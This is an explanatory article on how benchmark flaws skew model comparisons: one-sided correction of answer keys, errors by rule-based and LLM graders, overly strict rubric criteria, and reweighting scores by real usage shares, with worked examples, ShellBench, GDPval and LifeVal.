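Expert reviewers should reach their own verdict before they read a model's explanation. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers worked from the task, the tests and the original fix before they could use the agents' automated analysis. The agents were more cautious than the engineers. For example, they identified overly lenient tests as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

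### The danger of correcting only disputed items

Correcting only the items that a model disputes favors that model, because nobody checks the items where it gained a point by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose 10 of the firm's first 100 reference answers are wrong, and that models X and Y are equally good. Each gets 81 of the 90 sound items right. Of the 10 flawed items, X answers the first six correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the last four. Y repeats the mistake on the first four and answers the last six correctly. The firm already uses X, so it asks its experts to check only the items where X disagrees with the key:

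| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 85 | 85 |
| Corrected only where X disagreed | 91 | 83 |
| All ten corrected | 87 | 87 |

The partial correction has created an eight-point gap between two equal models. It has also removed six of the ten errors, so the firm would probably believe its benchmark had improved.

Some published audits have this weakness. For four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. On the physics questions from HLE, they removed 86 of 202, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise its score from 47.3% to 82.3% even if none of them were flawed. The higher score therefore adds little evidence that the benchmark was faulty beyond the physicists' judgment of the 86 questions.

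The selection may also have affected the comparison between models. Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 75.7% afterward, three points behind. Some of this gap could be because the researchers removed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and kept the ones that only Claude had failed.

Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of solids and other condensed matter, was better designed because experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same set of questions, which is much stronger evidence that the original benchmark had understated its ability.

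*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mix of the two approaches. Question writers at a workshop could see everyone's questions and the models' answers, and a language model reviewed every submission. The writers then did a final check of their own questions, but only those that no model had solved, and they may have overlooked the same errors twice.

The firm can guard against one-sided correction by also having experts check a random sample of the items that no model disputed. If they check 60 of these and find no errors, the error rate among undisputed items is probably below 5%. If they find three or four, they should check the rest. A random sample is also the only practical way to find mistakes that the answer key shares with every model.

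### Errors by the grader

Even with a correct reference answer, the grader can misjudge the reply. On two of the six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, a program with fixed rules compared each reply with the reference answer, and most of the apparent model errors were grading errors. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the program gave no credit.

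LLM judges are much better at recognizing equivalent answers, but they make mistakes of their own. ShellBench uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 tasks, one criterion at a time. To check this judge, Koc and colleagues sampled 290 of its decisions and had people make the same decisions without seeing its verdicts. For 278 of them, there was either a majority verdict or a single person's verdict to compare with:

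| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: fail | 16 | 64 |

The judge matched the human verdict in 250 of the 278 cases, or 89.9%, and kappa was 0.75. People agreed with the judge on 94% of the criteria it passed but only 80% of those it failed. On safety criteria, which cover things an agent must not do, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails.

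Wrong fails are especially harmful under ShellBench's all-or-nothing grading, because a single one fails the whole reply. The typical task has seven or eight criteria. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a reply meets, and these errors are independent, about 22% of flawless replies to a task with eight criteria will fail (1 − 0.97⁸). Wrong passes matter less, because a reply with three faults passes only if the judge misses all three.

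The real rate could be higher or lower than 3%. Koc and colleagues chose the decisions partly by the judge's verdict, so the sample doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs overall. They also didn't have people grade whole tasks, which would have measured the effect directly.

The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested. It came third with an average pass rate of 61.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra with 62.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. A judge may read an ambiguous criterion the same way it did when doing the task, which would help its own replies. Only 1.1 points separate the three models, so a small bias like this, or a few percent of wrong fails spread unevenly among them, could change the order. To rule this out, the builders would need to compare the judge's verdicts with people's separately for each model.

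### Would users share the criterion?

Sometimes the judge correctly applies a questionable criterion. In ShellBench's dinner task, 518 of 846 attempts failed only because they didn't name all the required files.

Zainab asked for the files behind the decision but didn't say how many she expected. The pass condition, which the agent never sees, lists five: the group's chat, her travel calendar, receipts showing what the group usually spends, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. An agent that relied on the chat and the booking confirmation, and truthfully named those two, would fail. Koc and colleagues note that the results don't show which files an agent had read, so we can't tell how many of the 518 left out a file they had used.

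A person who lets an agent search 180 files may want to see where its conclusions came from, especially when more is at stake than a dinner. But few people in Zainab's position would call a reply useless if it sent all four guests to the right restaurant on time and named three source files instead of five. All-or-nothing grading gives that reply the same score as one that sent the guests to the bistro that had closed for a private party. Under a simple partial-credit score that weights the nine criteria equally, a reply that failed only on sources would get 89%.

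Strict criteria can match what users want. In another ShellBench task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required the agent's plan to make sure someone picked up a child from school. Plans that didn't mention the pickup also failed, a standard most parents would agree with.

The invoicing firm can test its criteria by showing a few customers or experienced support staff replies that failed just one criterion. If nearly all of them would have been satisfied with replies that lack, say, a link to the help page, the firm should give that criterion less weight or remove it. It should also show them replies that passed every criterion. If they reject any of those, the rubric is missing something that customers care about.

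## How much can a skewed sample change the result, and can it be corrected?

A benchmark with correct reference answers and sensible criteria can still mislead if it tests kinds of request in the wrong proportions. Suppose the invoicing firm also wants to give its own staff a general chatbot, and has narrowed the choice to models A and B. It finds a public benchmark with 300 items: 100 requests for advice, 100 for help with writing and 100 for code. Once the chatbot is running, 60% of the staff's requests will be for advice, 30% for writing and 10% for code. With invented pass rates, the two ways of averaging look like this:

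| | Advice | Writing | Code | Average with equal weights | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.755 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The benchmark's published average weights the categories equally, so the firm would choose B. Its staff would then get about 35 more bad answers per 1,000 requests than with A.

B's lead on the benchmark comes entirely from code. We can see this by multiplying each category's share of use by the difference between the models:

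0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.035

A category can therefore decide the ranking even if few people use it, provided the models differ a lot on it. If advice and writing keep their ratio of two to one, A and B tie when code makes up about 17% of requests. Here is what would happen with the shares of code found in some of the collections described earlier:

| Source of the mix | Share of code | Result |
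|---|---|---|
| Copilot, low-activity users | 5.1% | A leads by 5.9 points |
| Copilot, high-activity users | 8.9% | A leads by 4.0 points |
| WildChat, low-activity users | 14.5% | A leads by 1.3 points |
| Arena-Hard | about 57% | B leads by about 19 points |

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, say that benchmarks generally emphasize code generation and factual recall, while people use AI for much more. A model that is strongest at those two tasks will therefore tend to look better on public benchmarks than in everyday use.

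The choice of weights also changed the ranking of models in a real evaluation, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, which tested ten models on 809 measures of whether a chatbot's behavior is good for its users. The models' scores for avoiding harmful behavior spanned 38.6 points, while their scores for helpful behavior spanned only 15.9, so the weight given to avoiding harm is likely to affect the ranking a great deal.

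Martinez recalculated published figures on how often queries trigger an AI-generated answer. The overall rate was 39.7% with one set of weights for three groups of queries and 70.5% with another, although the rates within the groups were the same.

Martinez points out that a model that is better in every category leads under any category weights. This may be why Arena-Hard and WildBench ranked 2024 models so similarly despite using different mixes of queries.

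### Calculating the reweighted score

If the firm knows the shares, it can correct the benchmark score without writing a single new item. The reweighted estimator is

θ̂ = Σ W_c ȳ_c

where W_c is category c's share of real requests and ȳ_c is the model's average score on that category's items. For A, this is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.755.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting benchmark results with weights taken from usage logs, and gives a theoretical reason why equal weights can be too optimistic. In its model, an AI system is less reliable where the gaps in its knowledge are wider, and users' tasks are more likely to fall in wide gaps because those gaps cover more of the possible tasks. Suppose there are two gaps, one three times as wide as the other, and the expected error is 1 in the narrow gap and 3 in the wide one. A benchmark that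 tests each gap once gives an average error of 2. Three quarters of users' tasks fall in the wide gap, so users' average error is 2.5. If the system's knowledge is scattered at random, users' average error is twice the benchmark's.

The bias can also go the other way. Model A does best on the requests the staff make most often, so equal weights understate its performance by about seven points.

The reweighted score is less precise than the number of items suggests, because it depends mostly on the 100 advice items. Its variance is

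Var(θ̂) = Σ W_c² s_c² / n_c

where n_c is the number of items in the category and s_c² is the variance of the model's scores on them. For items that are either passed or failed, s_c² is approximately ȳ_c(1 − ȳ_c). For A, the variance is

0.36 × 0.16/100 + 0.09 × 0.1875/100 + 0.01 × 0.25/100 = 0.00077

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.028, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.81. B's interval runs from 0.66 to 0.78. Both intervals are almost always too narrow, because the shares are usually estimates.

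A common way to express the loss of precision is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i. Each advice item has a weight of 0.6/100 = 0.006, each writing item 0.003, and each code item 0.001. The weights add up to 1 and their squares to 0.0046, so n_eff is 1/0.0046, or about 217. The weighted result from the 300 items is about as precise as a result from 217 items in the right proportions.

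This formula assumes that scores vary equally in every category. With the actual variances, the 300 items are worth 230 for A and 208 for B. The loss is much bigger when a benchmark has few items in the categories people use most. If 30 of the 300 items were on advice, 30 on writing and 240 on code, they would be worth only about 66.

Reweighting has removed the bias from the firm's comparison, but it hasn't shown that A is better. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, more than A's lead of 3.5. The firm would then need about 1,600 items in the same proportions for a lead of this size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. It would probably need fewer, because both models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong.

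With equal weights, B leads by 8.3 points, or 2.4 standard errors. A firm that looked only at the published scores and their margins of error would conclude with some confidence that B was better.

### Requests that the benchmark leaves out

Suppose the staff also ask for translations, images and meeting summaries, which make up 15% of their requests and don't appear in the benchmark. The 60/30/10 split then describes only the other 85%, so coverage is 85%. A's true average is

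0.85 × 0.755 + 0.15 × m

where m is its unknown score on the missing requests. Since m must be between 0 and 1, A's average is between 0.64 and 0.79. B's is between 0.61 and 0.76. A could be 18 points ahead or 12 points behind, so the order is undecided. More items on advice, writing and code wouldn't help, since these ranges already ignore sampling error.

B overtakes A if it scores at least 20 points higher on the missing requests, which is quite possible for a model that is 40 points better on code. Even if the firm assumes that both models score between 0.5 and 0.9 on the missing requests, as they do on the others, the result could range from a nine-point lead for A to a three-point lead for B. Without any such assumption, coverage would have to be about 97% to guarantee that A is ahead.

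If the firm tests both models on 40 random requests from the missing 15%, the uncertainty those requests add to each model's average shrinks from a 15-point range to about two points either way. Those 40 new items would help the firm far more than another few hundred on code.

Martinez proposes reporting similar ranges when the benchmark covers every category but the shares are unknown. Suppose the firm expects code to make up between 5% and 25% of requests, with the rest split two to one between advice and writing. A's average is then between 0.71 and 0.77, and B's between 0.71 and 0.75.

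Comparing such ranges can be misleading, however. If a model C scored two points lower than A in every category, its range would be 0.69 to 0.75, which overlaps with A's even though A is better whatever the shares are. The firm should therefore calculate the difference between two models under each possible set of shares. The difference between A and C is always two points, while the difference between A and B runs from six points in A's favor to four in B's.

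Martinez adds that evaluators should justify the range of possible weights before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick a range that produces the ranking they want.

### Do the kept items resemble the dropped ones?

Reweighting by category assumes that, within each category, the items in the benchmark resemble the requests left out. Filtering for difficulty breaks this assumption.

Suppose the benchmark's 100 advice items are all hard, but three quarters of the staff's requests for advice are easy. On easy requests, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.98. A's true score on advice is then 0.875 and B's is 0.91. The overall averages become 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, so B is the better model after all. Reweighting the three categories can't reveal this, because the benchmark has no easy advice items to weight more heavily.

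Weighting by finer categories can help correct a skewed sample. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote test prompts in different writing styles. Rewrites failed more often for hard questions, so the remaining set could contain too many easy ones. The researchers grouped the original prompts by difficulty, measured by the average score of all the models they tested, and weighted each group by its share of the original dataset. Statisticians call this post-stratification.

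The method worked there because the researchers could still run the models on every original prompt. A benchmark builder who has filtered out most of a log has no graded answers for the excluded queries. The builder would have to draw perhaps 50 requests per category at random from the unfiltered log, have experts grade the models' replies, and compare the scores with those on the benchmark's items. BenchBuilder's comparison of selected and random prompts doesn't settle whether the two sets of scores would differ, because it measured agreement with human voters.

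Even items with the same label can give different results. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking what benchmarks contain. A user describes a use, such as "programming in Python", and a language model writes a few example questions for it. An embedding search then finds similar items among tens of thousands from more than 20 benchmark suites, and the same language model removes those that are off topic. Changing "Python" to "Go", another programming language, sharply reduced the number of relevant items. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model writes Go.

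Diddee and colleagues also found that model rankings can depend on which relevant items a test includes. For questions about Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a BIG-bench multiple-choice test could rank near the bottom on text-completion items from another benchmark, HellaSwag. For "writing programming functions", the order of several mid-sized models changed between subsets of the relevant items.

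Some of these changes probably come from the item format, since picking an answer from a list is a different task from completing a text. Chance also affects results in small subsets. With only 20 items, a model that passes 70% of such items in the long run will outscore one that passes 75% about three times in ten. Whatever the cause, the confidence intervals above are too narrow, because they treat the 100 advice items as a random sample of all the advice the staff will ask for.

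Searches with the same tool give some evidence of how well public benchmarks cover everyday use. Diddee and colleagues searched for academic subjects, such as law, and for concrete applications derived from Clio's collection of real uses, such as winter gardening tips. A language model judged 89% of the 20 best matches at least partly relevant for the subjects, but only 56% for the applications. The benchmarks probably contain few items about such applications, because only 4.5% of randomly drawn items counted as relevant to an application, compared with 30% for a subject. Applications may also be harder to search for.

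### Where the true shares could come from

The invoicing firm has no log of its staff's requests because the chatbot isn't running yet. It could use the shares from someone else's data.

The best-known source is the working paper on ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which announced the paper in September 2025, called it the largest study of consumer use so far and reported that most conversations were about everyday tasks. OpenAI has since turned this work into a regularly updated series. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, describes a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Users can download monthly figures by type of work activity.

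The sample includes only personal accounts, both free and paid. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI says the sample "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases." If the firm took its weights from this source, it would probably give code too little weight, which would favor A.

Anthropic publishes similar data about Claude in its Economic Index, and Microsoft researchers have done so for Copilot. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares all three companies' data with a survey of American workers. The survey had four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64 in each. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They marked which tasks they did in their job, then which ones they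 regularly used generative AI for.

The four sources differed widely on which tasks people use AI for, and the correlation between any two was below 0.4. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the companies classify conversations. When a lawyer pastes in a contract clause and asks for a shorter version, the classifier usually has no information about the user's job. It may label the request "Edit written materials or documents", whereas in the survey the lawyer would have reported using AI to draft legal documents. The occupations for which O*NET lists that editing task employ only 2.4% of workers, but more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations ended up in that category.

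The sources also differ in that logs count messages and the survey counts workers. A programmer who sends 200 messages a day adds all of them to a log, but the survey counts her the same as a colleague who uses AI for the same task once a week. The survey relies on people's memory, covers only paid work in the US, and asks about ten tasks per job, but it includes people who don't use AI. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, so many workers did each task without AI, and logs contain nothing about how they work.

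The agreement is better for broad activities. Earlier rounds of the survey found that workers used AI most often for writing, which matches OpenAI's data. This is a reason to use broad categories such as advice, writing and code when borrowing weights. But broad categories make it less likely that the kept items resemble the dropped ones, since "advice" includes both tax law and winter gardening. Narrow categories make that resemblance more plausible, but their shares are less reliable.

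Borrowed shares are good enough for the firm to set a range, such as the 5% to 25% for code used above. It can narrow the range soon after the chatbot goes live. If the staff label 500 random requests and 10% are for code, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%. A leads B at every value in that range, assuming the scores within each category are right.

### When the shares change

Weights go out of date when the mix of requests changes. If code rises from 10% to 20% of the staff's requests, A's average falls to 0.727 and B's rises to 0.74, so the firm should switch models even though neither model has changed. Shifts of this size happen. Requests for writing nearly doubled their share of Copilot conversations within half a year.

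The shares of broad categories can also hold steady while the tasks within them change. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* reports that the balance between work and other use on personal accounts continued in line with past trends, while ChatGPT reached a broader mix of people in more countries. Among work tasks, content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval grew fastest. A benchmark with only two categories, "work" and "other", would have needed almost no reweighting, but its work items would have become less typical of what people were asking for at work.

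Builders can update the weights in minutes once they have each category's new share of requests, but they have to write new items when the content of a category changes. For example, a code category from 2024 might contain mostly requests to fix a short function, while the firm's staff now ask for a complete tool that downloads and checks bank statements. Giving the old items more weight would make the score less accurate if B is good at short functions and bad at complete tools.

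New weights and new items also make it harder to tell whether a model has improved. Suppose the next version of A scores 0.60 on code instead of 0.50 and the same on everything else, but code has risen to 20% of requests. The weighted score falls from 0.755 to 0.747, so the better model appears to be worse. With the old weights, the score would have risen to 0.765.

The firm should therefore report both numbers in the year it changes the weights. Similarly, it could replace a quarter of the items at a time and run the current model on both the old and the new ones. If the model scores ten points lower on the new code items, the firm knows that the requests have become harder or the new items are flawed, and that it shouldn't blame the next model for the drop.

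The mix also depends on where people use a chatbot. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, people were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, requests for information and clarification were the largest group. If the firm's staff start using the chatbot at home as well, the mix will change even if their needs stay the same.

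### Weighting by value instead of frequency

So far, the example has counted every request equally. But a good answer to a request for code might save an employee an hour, while good advice might save 5 minutes and help with writing 10. If the firm weights requests by the time they could save, advice and writing count for 25% each and code for 50%. B then leads by 0.80 to 0.64, so it saves more time even though A gives more good answers.

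Some benchmark developers choose tasks by economic value, without using a query log. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark for paid work, which covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. A typical task takes an expert seven hours.

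Patwardhan and colleagues argue that usage data lag behind what AI can do because people and companies take years to adopt a new technology. If no accountant at a firm has tried using AI for an audit, the usage log has no audits, but a benchmark built from occupations can include them.

GDPval doesn't include manual work, communication between colleagues, or tasks that require proprietary software. Its requests also describe exactly what to do, unlike most requests at work, and the models did worse when they had less context.

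GDPval's choice of occupations depends on wages, but each occupation has about 30 tasks regardless of wages or how many people work in it. The average over all tasks therefore weights occupations about equally, like the score that put B ahead of A, and readers who want a figure for the whole economy would have to reweight it. GDPval's builders have estimated the dollar value of each task from the time it takes and the median wage, so they could calculate such a figure.

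### What LifeVal adds

Activities outside work have no wages to measure their value, so OpenAI asked people what they would pay. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) started from the American Time Use Survey and a collection of similar surveys from other countries. It didn't weight activities by time, because people spend a third of their lives asleep, which an assistant can't do for them, while choosing health insurance takes a few hours a year but matters a great deal.

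The researchers asked respondents to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could give advice and handle digital tasks. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents stated the most they would have paid for its help throughout 2025. The researchers then planned the number of test tasks for each activity in proportion to the total amount people would have paid. Household activities and services made up 29% of the total across all activities, caring for others 19%, and eating and drinking 0.2%.

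OpenAI announced 3,995 respondents, according to Park (2026) in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Yang and colleagues report 3,837 completed surveys and kept 1,826 of them. They excluded respondents who failed any of five questions that checked whether they were paying attention and understood what the assistant could do. The final list has 148 activities, so each estimate is based on at most about 370 answers on average.

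People who put a dollar figure on something that doesn't exist are mostly guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers depend on the wording and on respondents' imagination. When the researchers compared the results with household spending, wages in related occupations and people's reported feelings during each activity, they found only a moderate relationship (R² of about 0.4). Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a family that needs help applying for food aid may value that help highly but be able to pay very little for it.

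The finished benchmark also can't reflect the planned proportions very closely. The plan called for 702 tasks in 148 categories, but LifeVal has only 169 tasks. If every category has at least one, only 21 tasks are left to give extra weight to the categories people value far more than others. According to Park, the score counts all 169 tasks equally.

On this measure, OpenAI's models improved from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The progress since GPT-5.2 is too large to be an effect of the weighting, but a slightly different weighting could easily reverse the order of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Park found no public release of the tasks, so outsiders can't check.

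LifeVal uses records of real conversations, but not to choose its tasks. Its task writers had personally done the tasks several times, and they shared their ChatGPT histories so that a model could look up their preferences. Builders of log-based benchmarks usually discard requests that depend on someone's history, because a grader can't tell what a stranger would have wanted. LifeVal can include them because the person who made the request writes the rubric.

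The three approaches find different things:

| | Query log | GDPval | LifeVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides which tasks matter | How often users ask | Contribution to GDP, total wages | What people say they would pay |
| What it is good at finding | Real wording, uses that nobody foresaw | Paid work that people don't yet bring to AI | Rare but important personal tasks |
| What it tends to miss | People who don't use the system, requests they have given up on | Manual work, teamwork, vague requests | Paid work, activities newer than the surveys, needs outside the US |

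Some activities can only be found in a log. Clio found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for image generators, which no time-use survey from before 2022 could have listed. Of the three sources, only a log also records how people phrase a request when they are in a hurry.

The invoicing firm could check its help desk log against a list of its customers' tasks. If sales tax ranks high among the tasks small businesses struggle with but makes up only 0.1% of help desk messages, the firm can phone twenty customers to ask whether they have given up asking or don't need help. If they would like help, the firm should add tax questions to the benchmark and report that score separately, since there is no meaningful share of use to weight it by.
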